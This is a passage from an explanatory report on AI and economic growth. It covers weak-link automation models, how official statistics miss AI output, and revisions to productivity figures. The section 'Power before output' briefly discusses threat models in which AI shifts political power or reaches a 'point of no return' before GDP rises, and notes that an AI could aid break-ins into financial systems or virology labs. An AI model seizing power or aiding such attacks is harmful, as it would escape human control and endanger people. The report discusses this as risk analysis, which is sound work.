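The phrase "nothing else changes" matters a great deal, because it means that people whose work machines take over add nothing to output anywhere else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people and equipment already in place, the exponent would rise to 1 ÷ (1 − *σ*):

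| Automated work | σ | Gain if the freed workers add nothing elsewhere | Gain if they are fully productive elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |

The last column is too optimistic, because an accountant would need time and tools to become a good electrician. Still, weak links limit the gain from automating software far more reliably than they limit the gain from automating all office work.

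The value of *σ* matters just as much, because the calculated gain grows without limit as *σ* approaches 1. One review of many studies put the average elasticity between capital and labor at 0.3, while more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than that between capital and labor, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks.

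### How slowly growth could accelerate

In reality machines take over more tasks every year, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate the process over time, including the feedback from output to research. The outcome depends on how fast machines improve:

- **At the historical pace of American business.** Annual growth in income per person reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at constant growth.
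- **At the pace of the computer industry.** Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

At the slower pace, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. We therefore couldn't tell from growth data from the 2030s or 2040s which outcome was coming.

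The slow scenario depends on a fragile measurement. To estimate how much work machines had taken over since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each sector's tasks and judge how far firms had automated them at different dates. From its answers, they calculated that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If automation advanced half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

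### How long a bottleneck lasts

A task holds back the economy only for as long as people have to do it. Past growth came mostly from automating such bottlenecks one after another. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth in American business since then would not have happened.

The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will take over tasks fast enough for the explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues describe. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones and Tonetti's paper, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than they do and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that the gains come late, because growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

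In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines learn tasks from data, and each halving of the share of tasks left to people takes longer than the one before. Growth still eventually becomes explosive, as long as the economy keeps adding capital.

Benjamin Jones doubts that automation would be enough to speed up GDP growth, because adding more machines often doesn't produce more of what people want. If AI drove every car, a city could put twice as many cars on the road, but nobody would arrive sooner, and the extra traffic might slow everyone down. Faster travel requires a new kind of vehicle, so the bottleneck is invention.

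Research also has bottlenecks. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. If that share is 20 percent, machines that are 10 percent better make research about 2 percent faster. The share can grow as AI learns more research tasks, but some steps take time however capable the researcher is. For example, an AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait until one was built.

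In a published reply to Jones, Davidson argues that the economy could grow a great deal before such limits mattered. Expert advice is scarce today, and AI could provide unlimited medical, legal and business advice, teaching and entertainment without new roads or factories. AI could also guide less skilled workers through practical jobs in real time. Davidson accepts that these services would make up a smaller share of GDP as they became abundant, but expects very large gains first. Growth in the two-sector example is also fast in the early years and slow later.

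Another of Davidson's arguments is less convincing. Average output per person worldwide is about $10,000 a year, but some people consume more than $1 million worth. If AI let everyone consume that much, output would rise a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth. Davidson says this wouldn't need much new infrastructure, but rich people spend heavily on large houses, travel and other people's time, which are hard to supply to eight billion people.

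Some economists argue that GDP growth could stay ordinary even without bottlenecks. Anson Ho's summary of Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes how technology could in principle advance many orders of magnitude faster with little change in real GDP growth. One reason is new products. According to *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation*, full automation speeds up GDP growth in standard models, but that result can fail once a model includes the arrival of new goods. People who already have plenty of older goods may spend most of their money on the latest inventions, which are still scarce. Those inventions then hold back GDP growth as Baumol's slow sectors do, even though machines make them.

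### Regulation and construction

Benjamin Jones estimates that income per person in the United States is about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Growth of 30 percent a year would multiply that income by 700 in 25 years. Jones finds this hard to imagine, partly because the economy would have to replace so much of its equipment. The change from horses to airplanes required airports, supply chains and pilots, and left little use for stables and coach drivers. At 30 percent growth, changes on that scale would have to happen every few years.

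People who lose from such changes can also block them. Airlines and pilots would have good reason to lobby against whatever replaced airplanes, and governments already struggle to help displaced workers at ordinary growth rates. Most of the world's population lives in countries that haven't managed to make full use of existing technology. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* applies this argument to housing and medicine, where governments might keep even very capable AI from changing much.

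Davidson replies that AI could do most of the work in a regulated profession while a licensed person approves it, and that places with looser rules would prosper until others copied them. This is plausible for law or accounting but less so for housing, where a permit for one building does little to help the next town.

With delays like these, AI could be capable of transforming the economy years before it does so. The delays postpone growth but don't necessarily reduce it, and a long delay could even make the eventual jump more sudden if several generations of technology reached the market together.

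### Power before output

If output lags behind capability, AI's most important effects might come before GDP growth speeds up. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that this makes GDP a poor guide to the risks of AI. In his view, the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster, is what matters for those risks. He thinks it will probably come before growth in world output speeds up, though he says it could come years after.

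Advances in AI would cause both a shift in political power and faster GDP growth, but the two may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. To automate millions of jobs, AI has to be cheaper than the people who do them. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for that, but it could still direct a political movement. Accelerating the whole economy also means designing products, building factories and beating established firms, which takes years. Power can shift faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. In a cold war over AI, governments might also keep their best systems secret, so hardly anyone could buy them.

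Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader objected that growth was already rising by 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, since growth would speed up there first, but he stood by most of his argument.

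The precedent is loose, as Kokotajlo says. The general point is stronger, and Charles Jones reaches it from the economics of weak links. A chain gets stronger only if its weakest link does, but it breaks if any link breaks. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might therefore add little to GDP while helping a criminal break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff relies on GDP, makes the best case for using it as the measure. He told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. He argued that companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they can deploy each generation in the months or years before a much better one arrives.

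GDP also has practical advantages. Statistical agencies publish it regularly, and it covers all kinds of paid work, including work that no AI benchmark tests. Kokotajlo would instead judge a takeoff by factors such as whether small failures give warning of large ones, how aware people are of the risks and how strange the world has become. He admits that this definition has no precise criteria. His objection to GDP is mainly about danger, and no measure is better than productivity for judging whether AI has made the economy more productive.

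### What low growth can rule out

If American productivity growth stays near 2 percent a year until the mid-2030s, that would be strong evidence that AI had not taken over a third of the economy's work. With *σ* at 0.3, automating that much work would add about 6 percentage points a year to GDP growth for a decade if the displaced workers were fully productive elsewhere.

If displaced workers left work altogether, GDP growth would rise by less than 2 points, which is not far above an ordinary boom. But hours worked would fall by perhaps half, so output per hour would more than double, growing about 9 percent a year faster. Automation on this scale could fail to show up in the productivity figures only if most displaced workers took jobs where they produced very little.

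Low growth would also count against Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario, in which income per person grows 4.2 percent a year in 2020 and more than 6 percent in 2030. The United States has not sustained 4.2 percent growth since 2020. If growth is still near 2 percent in 2030, machines across the economy can't be improving as the scenario assumes.

AI could remake a small industry, cure diseases or change the balance of military power without visibly affecting GDP growth. Even unlimited free software would add at most about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over a decade by the estimates above, which is within the ordinary swings of the data. An economy moving toward full automation at the historical pace would still be growing at about 2.5 percent a year in 2075.

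## How much AI-related output do official statistics miss?

Growth can look slower than it is because official statistics miss some output. Many people use AI without paying for it, and price indexes lag behind improvements in its quality. Firms that adopt AI also build up skills and new ways of working that the national accounts don't count as investment. On current estimates, these omissions might lower measured annual growth by up to about a percentage point. That could make an ordinary technology boom look weak, but it is far too little to hide explosive growth.

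### Free and cheap services

GDP measures what people pay for goods and services, which is often less than those things are worth to them. Economists call the difference consumer surplus. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot but has a $20 subscription adds $20 to monthly GDP and gets $30 of surplus. If the chatbot is free, the user's spending adds nothing to GDP and the surplus is $50.

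Statisticians leave this surplus out on purpose. GDP measures production for the market, so it also excludes home cooking and parents' care for their children. GDP can therefore fall when people become better off. If a family stops paying a tutor because a free chatbot explains algebra well enough, recorded output drops by the tutor's fee until the family spends the money on something else.

Economists can estimate the surplus by offering people money to give a service up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would go without all AI tools for a month in exchange for a stated sum. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Fewer people refuse as the offer rises, and the area under the resulting curve gives the average value per user. Multiplying that by the number of users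 and by twelve months gives the annual total:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase since then came entirely from new users. For comparison, consumers around the world paid the main providers only about $14 billion for generative AI in 2025.

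American GDP is about $30 trillion, so a surplus of $183 billion is about 0.6 percent of it. The surplus grew by $67 billion over the year, so including it in GDP would have raised that year's growth by about 0.2 percentage points.

Even that small figure is uncertain. The average is more than ten times the median, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. About 12 percent of users refused even $500 a month, and the calculation values their access at $500. If all of them would also refuse $1,000, raising the cap to $1,000 would add $60 a month to the average, an increase of almost half. But the figure could also be too high, because the offers were hypothetical and people may demand more in a survey than they would accept in cash. Nearly half of the users in the 2026 survey also used AI for work, so some of what they value may be time saved on the job. GDP already includes anything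 extra they produce in that time.

A fair comparison would also subtract the surplus from whatever AI replaced. If a person asks a chatbot instead of using a free search engine, only the improvement counts as new surplus. The gap between what people pay and what they gain also predates AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured only about 3 percent of the social returns from major technologies in the late twentieth century. GDP has therefore long understated the benefits of new technology, and free AI services distort its growth rate only if the gap is widening faster than it used to.

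### How quality enters a price index

For services that people do pay for, the main difficulty is separating price from quantity. Statisticians know how much buyers spent, and they divide it by a price index, or deflator, to get real output. The index should account for changes in quality. If this year's $1,000 laptop is twice as useful as last year's $1,000 laptop, the index should show that the price has halved, because buyers get twice as much computing for the same money.

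Suppose spending on an AI service doubles while its quality-adjusted price halves. Buyers spend twice as much, and each dollar buys twice as much, so real output is four times as large. Recorded output depends entirely on how much of the price change the statisticians catch:

| Price change in the index | Recorded real output (previous year = 100) |
|---|---|
| Falls by half, which is correct | 400 |
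| No change | 200 |
| Rises 20%, because sellers charge more for better features | 167 |

If consumers initially spent 0.5 percent of GDP on the service and nothing else in the economy changed, measured GDP growth would be about 1.1 percent with the correct index and 0.5 percent with an index that showed no price change. Consumer spending on generative AI in 2025 was less than a tenth of the amount in this example, so a similar mistake would have had a much smaller effect.

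Statisticians have two main ways to adjust prices for changes in quality. In the matched-model method, they follow the price of the same product from month to month. When a better version comes out, sellers usually discount the old one, and statisticians use that discount as a proxy for the value of the improvement. In a hedonic adjustment, they estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or speed, and subtract the value of added features from the change in price.

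Neither method works well for AI services. Companies update subscription products continuously, so the old version may not be on sale at a discount. The features that matter, such as whether a model gives sound legal advice, are hard to list, and it is harder still to put a price on them. Many companies also add AI to products that people already buy, so the AI has no separate price.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried to build the missing price index. They grouped models by their performance on standard tests and followed the cheapest model in each group. The price per token, roughly a word fragment, fell by about 97 percent a year. But models' responses to test questions became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell by about 94 percent a year. Official statisticians regard a quality-adjusted fall of 20 or 30 percent a year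 as exceptional even for semiconductors.

A 94 percent fall in price over a year means a dollar buys about 16 times as much. Spending on AI computing in the United States rose by about 144 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI output, including the training of new models, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

Test scores may be a poor measure of economic value, and surveys of users suggest that the gap between the two is large. If the value of AI services to consumers had grown 20-fold each year, the average sum they demanded to give up AI should have soared. It rose 27 percent between July 2025 and March 2026 and then slipped. A model that solves harder mathematics problems is worth little extra to someone who wants a recipe. The 94 percent figure is a reasonable estimate of how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls, but it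 probably far overstates how fast a typical user's benefit per dollar grows.

### What statistical agencies do now

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP, has no price index for AI. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, by three BEA economists (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), explains that the bureau's tables are detailed enough to separate three types of circular saw blade but have no product category for AI alone. AI spending is spread across software, computer services, research and chips. BEA does adjust the price of ready-made business software for quality, and it has bought private data on cloud computing prices. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026), by the same economists, says that tracking AI prices would probably require private data too.

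Consumer software shows how badly an index can go wrong. Its official price had fallen by an average of 5.3 percent a year for 25 years. Between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose at an annualized rate of 73 percent, an increase that Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, examined for the Federal Reserve. They found several likely errors:

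- **The wrong products.** BEA borrowed the index from the consumer price index, where the category includes flash drives. Flash drive prices had jumped about 70 percent because data centers were buying up memory chips, but BEA's own category contains no flash drives.
- **No explicit adjustment for quality.** A spreadsheet program with an AI assistant is better than one without. If the company raises the subscription price when it adds the assistant, the index records inflation.
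- **Confusion between price and use.** As subscribers ask more questions, the company's computing costs rise, and it may raise its flat fee to cover them. The index shows a higher price even though customers are also getting more.

The product mismatch explained up to a quarter of software's contribution to the rise in goods prices. Combined with one of several possible quality adjustments, it could offset well over half of the rise in the software index. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), more recent work from the Federal Reserve, also suggests that added AI features may explain part of the increase in software prices.

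Overstated prices lower recorded output. Software added about two-thirds of a percentage point to annualized core inflation, which excludes food and energy, during those four months. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so if the whole contribution had been an error, recorded annualized GDP growth would have been roughly 0.4 points too low. Economists at the Richmond Fed put software's contribution to inflation over a full year much lower, at a little over 0.15 points, which was still a record.

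BEA has since switched to a new index that combines the consumer software index with producer prices for games and for hosting services. It announced the change in *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) and confirmed it in August (BEA 2026). The new index reduces the product mismatch but doesn't put a value on improvements in AI. BEA's director, Arora (2026), also promised experimental statistics on the size of the AI economy before the end of the year. These would measure how much AI the country produces but wouldn't measure how much more productive AI users have become. Brookings has published a more ambitious plan for separate accounts that would cover AI-related capital, services, shifts in employment and household time.

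### Why errors in business purchases mostly cancel

Businesses buy much of the AI sold, and mismeasuring the price of those purchases has little effect on total GDP. In an example from Highfill and colleagues, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, the value of the final product. The AI provider contributes $25 of that and the software company $75.

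Now suppose the quality-adjusted price of the code generator has halved, but statisticians miss the fall. In the previous year's prices, the provider really supplied $50 worth of AI:

| In the previous year's prices | Recorded | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider's contribution | $25 | $50 |
| Software company's contribution | $100 − $25 = $75 | $100 − $50 = $50 |
| GDP | $100 | $100 |

The error moves $25 of output from the AI provider to its customer and leaves the total unchanged. As a result, the AI industry looks less productive than it is, and the industries that use AI look more productive than they are.

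The errors don't cancel for consumer purchases, exports or investment. Training a new model, for example, counts as research, which BEA treats as investment. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American companies used about $110 billion of computing for training and research in 2025, up from $45 billion in 2024. Better methods roughly tripled what each unit of computing could achieve. If official price indexes missed all of that improvement, they understated GDP growth in 2025 by about 0.3 percentage points.

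Errors in the price of the customer's own product also remain. If the code generator lets the software company deliver a much better program for the same $100, GDP should rise, but measured GDP will rise only if the deflator for custom software reflects the improvement. This is why Korinek and McKelvey's upper limit for the total error is so high. If all the quality gains in AI had passed directly into final products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They do not suggest that this happened, and they do not consider today's errors large enough to change the headline figures materially.

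### Intangible capital and the productivity J-curve

As with electricity, firms have to retrain workers and rewrite procedures before AI is of much use to them. Economists call the result intangible capital because it has no physical form but helps produce output for years. The national accounts include some of it, such as software and research, but not most of the spending on training and reorganization.

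Syverson gives an example in the essay for the Economic Innovation Group. If a company pays a team to put up an office building, the accounts record a new asset as output, but if it pays the same team to redesign the organization around AI, the accounts record the wages as a cost and no output.

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) worked out how this omission affects measured productivity over time. True output is recorded output plus the intangible assets firms build for themselves. When firms start building those assets faster, they divert workers from making products to sell. Recorded output falls while hours worked stay the same, so measured productivity growth understates true growth.

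The error on the input side comes later. Once the new procedures are in use, they help to produce goods that the accounts do record. But the accounts don't list the procedures as capital, so growth accounting subtracts too little for the growth of inputs. TFP, the remainder, is then too high. In simplified form:

*measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − s × (growth of unrecorded investment − growth of recorded output) + v × (growth of unrecorded capital − growth of recorded inputs)*

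Here *s* is unrecorded investment as a share of all output, and *v* is the share of income that unrecorded capital earns. Early in a boom, investment rises quickly before much capital has built up, so the negative term is larger. Later, investment levels off while the capital stock is still growing, so the positive term is larger. When everything grows at the same rate, both terms are zero.

Consider an economy of 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. For three years, five of them redesign the way the others work. Each year of one person's redesign work creates an asset worth one unit, which then adds 0.2 units to output every year and never wears out:

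| Year | Workers on redesign | Recorded output | Output including redesign | Recorded productivity growth | True productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 100 | −5.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 5 | 96 | 101 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 97 | 102 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 103 | 103 | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 103 | 103 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A chart of recorded output would dip and then rise above its starting point, roughly in a J shape. Productivity seems to collapse in year 1 although nothing has gone wrong, and it seems to boom in year 4 because five people have gone back to their old jobs. Output per worker is measured correctly again from year 4 on, but TFP is not. The extra 3 units are the return on 15 units of capital missing from the accounts, so they appear as a 3 percent gain in TFP that never took place. A real economy would go through the same stages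 far more gradually, because firms don't all start and stop at once.

Nobody records these investments directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred their size from stock prices. When investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets that the accounts leave out. After adjusting for the intangible capital that accompanied computer hardware and software, they estimated that American TFP was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. That gap would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth if it had built up over twenty years, or a little under 0.4 points if over forty. The estimate is rough because stock prices also reflect monopoly power and investors' moods.

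In the essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson writes that official statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade with earlier technologies, by a total of more than 10 percent. By that reasoning, slow productivity growth would not show that AI had failed, even after most firms had adopted it.

There is some evidence of a J-curve in individual firms. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) describes a study by McElheran and colleagues in which American manufacturers' labor productivity fell soon after they adopted AI and later grew. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if new systems disrupted production for a while, in which case the early loss would be real and not a mistake in the accounts.

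The J-curve is also hard to refute from productivity data alone, because slow growth can be interpreted as the dip and fast growth as the payoff. Brynjolfsson argues that the payoff has already begun in the United States. The theory predicts more firmly that a dip caused by unrecorded investment should come while firms are spending heavily on training and reorganization, and that the payoff should come when that spending levels off. Testing this would require regular figures on that spending, which the official accounts don't provide.

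### Did mismeasurement hide the last boom?

Economists have already had a long argument about whether statistics were missing a technology boom. The slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004 came just as smartphones, search engines and social media spread. Some people concluded that growth had continued in forms that the statistics couldn't capture. In 2017 Syverson tested this idea in several ways:

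- **Other countries.** If uncounted digital output explained the slowdown, countries that made or used more digital technology should have slowed down more. Syverson found no such relationship, although the slowdown was widespread. It affected 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, according to a later talk, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022).
- **Consumer surplus.** If productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, American output would have been about $3 trillion a year larger by the mid-2010s. The highest estimate of the surplus from internet services was less than a third of that.
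- **The digital industries.** These industries were too small to account for the missing output unless their true growth had been several times the recorded rate.
- **Incomes.** Companies that pay people to make free products create income without matching sales. Recorded income did exceed recorded spending after 2004, but the gap had opened before the slowdown, and it came from high profits instead of wages.

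David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf reached a similar conclusion in 2016 by correcting the price indexes. They found that official figures had understated improvements in computer hardware both before and after 2004. Because American factories made more of that hardware during the boom before 2004, correcting the errors raised productivity growth more in those years and made the later slowdown look slightly worse. They thought free services such as web search brought real benefits, but mostly by helping people get more from their leisure time, which doesn't show that businesses had become more productive.

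In one of the six tests for a singularity, Nordhaus looked for the missing gains in the industries that use information technology. If statisticians understate the quality of the computing that a bank or retailer buys, the buyer looks more productive than it is, as with the software company and its code generator. A hidden boom in computing should therefore have raised measured productivity growth elsewhere in the economy, but Nordhaus found no such rise.

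A measurement error can hide a rise in growth only if the error grows too. If statisticians miss half a point of growth every year, they will report 1.5 percent when true growth is 2 percent, and 4.5 percent when it is 5. Reported output will fall further below its true level each year, but reported growth will still rise by 3 points. To hide that rise, the error would have to increase from half a point to 3.5 points just as growth sped up.

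Korinek and McKelvey accept the earlier conclusion about semiconductors and the internet but argue that AI could be different. Those technologies made people more productive, so their effect was limited by the number of people and the hours in a day. AI may replace human work altogether, which would remove that limit. This is a better reason to expect larger effects than to expect official statistics to miss them. If AI did work that now earns people trillions of dollars in wages, its prices would have to compete with those wages, and the payments would appear in the national accounts. Korinek and McKelvey themselves expect the price of AI services to fall more slowly at that stage, which would make AI's growth easier to see in GDP.

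### How large the error would have to be

Official statistics might currently miss about 0.3 points of annual growth from improvements in model training. If AI requires as much unrecorded investment as computing did, they might miss another 0.4 to 0.7 points because of the J-curve. Together these errors total 0.7 to 1 point, not counting free services, which GDP excludes by design. They probably affect comparisons with the past by less than that, since the 1.5 percent baseline comes from years when the statistics missed similar things.

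An error of that size matters for the lower cutoffs. An economy with recorded labor productivity growth of 2.7 percent a year would seem to be in an ordinary boom, when its true growth might have reached the 3.5 percent cutoff. But an error of one percentage point is not large compared with the usual swings in the data. GDP grew at an annualized rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Both figures may be revised.

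Hiding much faster growth would take far larger errors. Suppose an economy starts with output of $30 trillion and official statistics show growth of 2 percent a year. The table gives the annual output, in constant prices, that they would have to miss:

| True growth | Missed output in year 1 | In year 5 | In year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.9 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $12.3 trillion |
| 30% | $8.4 trillion | $78 trillion | $377 trillion |

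**Free services.** The consumer surplus from generative AI grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026. Even if all of this surplus counted as output, it would have to grow about 13 times as fast to hide 5 percent output growth for one year, and about 125 times as fast to hide 30 percent.

**Price indexes.** The error needed here depends on how much final spending goes to products with faulty deflators. The next table shows how much faster prices would have to fall than the official indexes indicate:

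| Share of final spending affected | Missed annual price fall that hides 5% growth | Missed annual price fall that hides 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% | More than 99.99% |
| 10% | 25% | 91% |
| 50% | 6% | 38% |
| 100% | 3% | 22% |

Official statistics could fail to show growth of 5 percent under unusual conditions. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and a missed price fall of 77 percent a year is less than the 94 percent that Korinek and McKelvey calculate for AI services. If consumers and investors spent 2 percent of GDP on AI, and if better test scores were worth that much to them, official growth could be at least 3 percentage points too low. Both conditions would have to hold year after year, and the surveys of users are evidence against the second. For growth of 30 percent to go unrecorded, statisticians would have to miss enormous price falls across most of the economy.

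For unrecorded investment in intangible capital to hide growth of 5 percent for five years, it would have to rise to 13 to 14 percent of output, almost as much as all recorded private investment. Such a rise could hide fast growth for a year or two, but after five years it would be hard to miss, because millions of people would be working on reorganization instead of making things to sell. If growth were 30 percent, unrecorded investment would have to reach 70 percent of output by the fifth year.

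Spending in current dollars provides another check because it doesn't depend on a price index. If spending and true output both rose 5 percent in a year, true inflation would be zero, although the official index would show about 3 percent. People might well miss that difference, especially if it came from better quality at unchanged prices. If true output rose 30 percent a year while spending still rose 5 percent, the same money would buy about a quarter more each year and almost twice as much after three years. Households would notice that whatever the official index showed.

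## How late and how provisional are the official figures?

The first official growth figures come out within weeks of the end of a quarter, but government statisticians keep revising them for about five years. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that American labor productivity had grown at an annualized rate of 1.4 percent in the second quarter. By November it had raised that estimate to 2.1 percent.

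### One quarter's path through the statistics

The table follows the second quarter of 2026, which ended on June 30. The dates from 2027 on assume that the agencies keep to their usual schedules:

| Date | Time since the quarter ended | Release | Annualized growth in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30, 2026 | 30 days | First GDP estimate | GDP 1.5% |
| August 6 | 37 days | First productivity estimate | Productivity 1.4% |
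| August 26 | 57 days | Second GDP estimate | GDP 1.5% |
| September 3 | 65 days | Revised productivity | Productivity 1.4% |
| September 30 | 3 months | Third GDP estimate and annual GDP update | GDP 2.2%, as reported in November |
| November 5 | 4 months | Productivity revised again | Productivity 2.1% |
| February 2027 | 7 months | Payroll benchmark, first round | – |
| September 2027 | 15 months | Next annual GDP update | – |
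| About November 2027 | 17 months | TFP in major industries for 2026 | – |
| February 2028 | 19 months | Payroll benchmark, second round | – |
| 2028 | About 2 years | Comprehensive GDP revision | – |
| 2028–29 | 2 to 3 years | Tax returns and detailed industry surveys for 2026 | – |

BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) came out a week after the first GDP estimate because BLS takes its output figures from the GDP accounts. In September BLS left the figure at 1.4 percent. The higher figure of 2.1 percent appeared on November 5 with the first estimate for the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). (By coincidence, productivity growth over the year to the third quarter was also 2.1 percent.)

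BEA revised second-quarter GDP growth up by the same 0.7 points, so the productivity revision probably came mostly from output. There was an early sign of this in August, when BEA's figures showed growth of 2.2 percent in gross domestic income but still 1.5 percent in GDP. Gross domestic income adds up wages, profits and other incomes, and should in principle equal GDP.

The annual GDP update usually covers the past five years, according to BEA. In the 2026 update, BEA planned to add business tax returns and a detailed Census Bureau survey of businesses for 2023. Some of the best evidence on what American firms produced in 2023 therefore reached the accounts almost three years late.

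TFP figures come out later than labor productivity figures because BLS calculates TFP only for whole years. BLS published the 2025 figures in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* on November 20, 2026. Anyone checking whether AI made a particular industry more efficient in spring 2026 will have to wait until late 2027, and will then get a single figure for the whole year.

### Why revisions affect productivity more than GDP

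Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours. When that difference is small compared with the two figures, an error in either one causes a proportionally larger error in productivity growth. Suppose output grows 4 percent and hours grow 2.5 percent, so productivity grows 1.5 percent. If better data lower output growth by an eighth, to 3.5 percent, productivity growth falls by a third, to 1 percent.

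*Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2016) gives two reasons. First, firms tend to use more labor when they produce more, so productivity varies less than output, and an error of a given size matters more. Second, revisions to output and hours move together less closely than output and hours themselves do, so the errors are less likely to cancel. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) puts the correlation between the two sets of revisions at only 0.17, on a scale where 1 means they move in step.

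The nonfarm business sector also accounts for a disproportionate share of GDP revisions, because BEA estimates most output in the rest of the economy from payroll and administrative records that change little afterward. If a revision lowers GDP growth by 0.5 points and is entirely in nonfarm business, it lowers that sector's output growth by about 0.66 points.

The estimate of output is less reliable than the estimate of hours. BEA makes its first estimate of output before many of the figures it needs exist, so it fills the gaps with projections and indirect evidence such as how cold the weather was. Hours come mainly from a monthly survey of employers, and most of the late replies are in by the time BLS publishes its first productivity figure. In March 2026, according to Haver Analytics (2026), BLS cut its estimate of productivity growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.8 to 1.8 percent,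 less than three weeks after first reporting it. The estimate of output growth had fallen from 2.6 to 1.5 percent, while the figure for hours had not changed.

### How far off first estimates are

Glaser and colleagues, who work at BLS, compared the first estimate of productivity growth for each quarter from 2000 to 2015 with the estimate five years later. The two differed by an average of 1.64 percentage points, in a period when annual productivity growth averaged about 2 percent. The first estimates explained only 46 percent of the variation in the later ones. Estimates for January to March were the least reliable, and early revisions did not help predict the direction of later ones.

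Recent quarters have been similarly unstable. The table combines figures from BLS releases (BLS, BLS) with reports by investingLive (2025), CME Group, Quartz (2026) and Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*:

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2.4% | 3.3%, then 4.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
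| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 1.4%, then 2.1% |

BEA first estimated GDP growth for the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0 percent, then lowered it to 1.6 percent and later raised it to 2.1 percent, Quartz reported. It made the last revision mainly because imports, which are subtracted from spending to calculate GDP, were lower than it had estimated.

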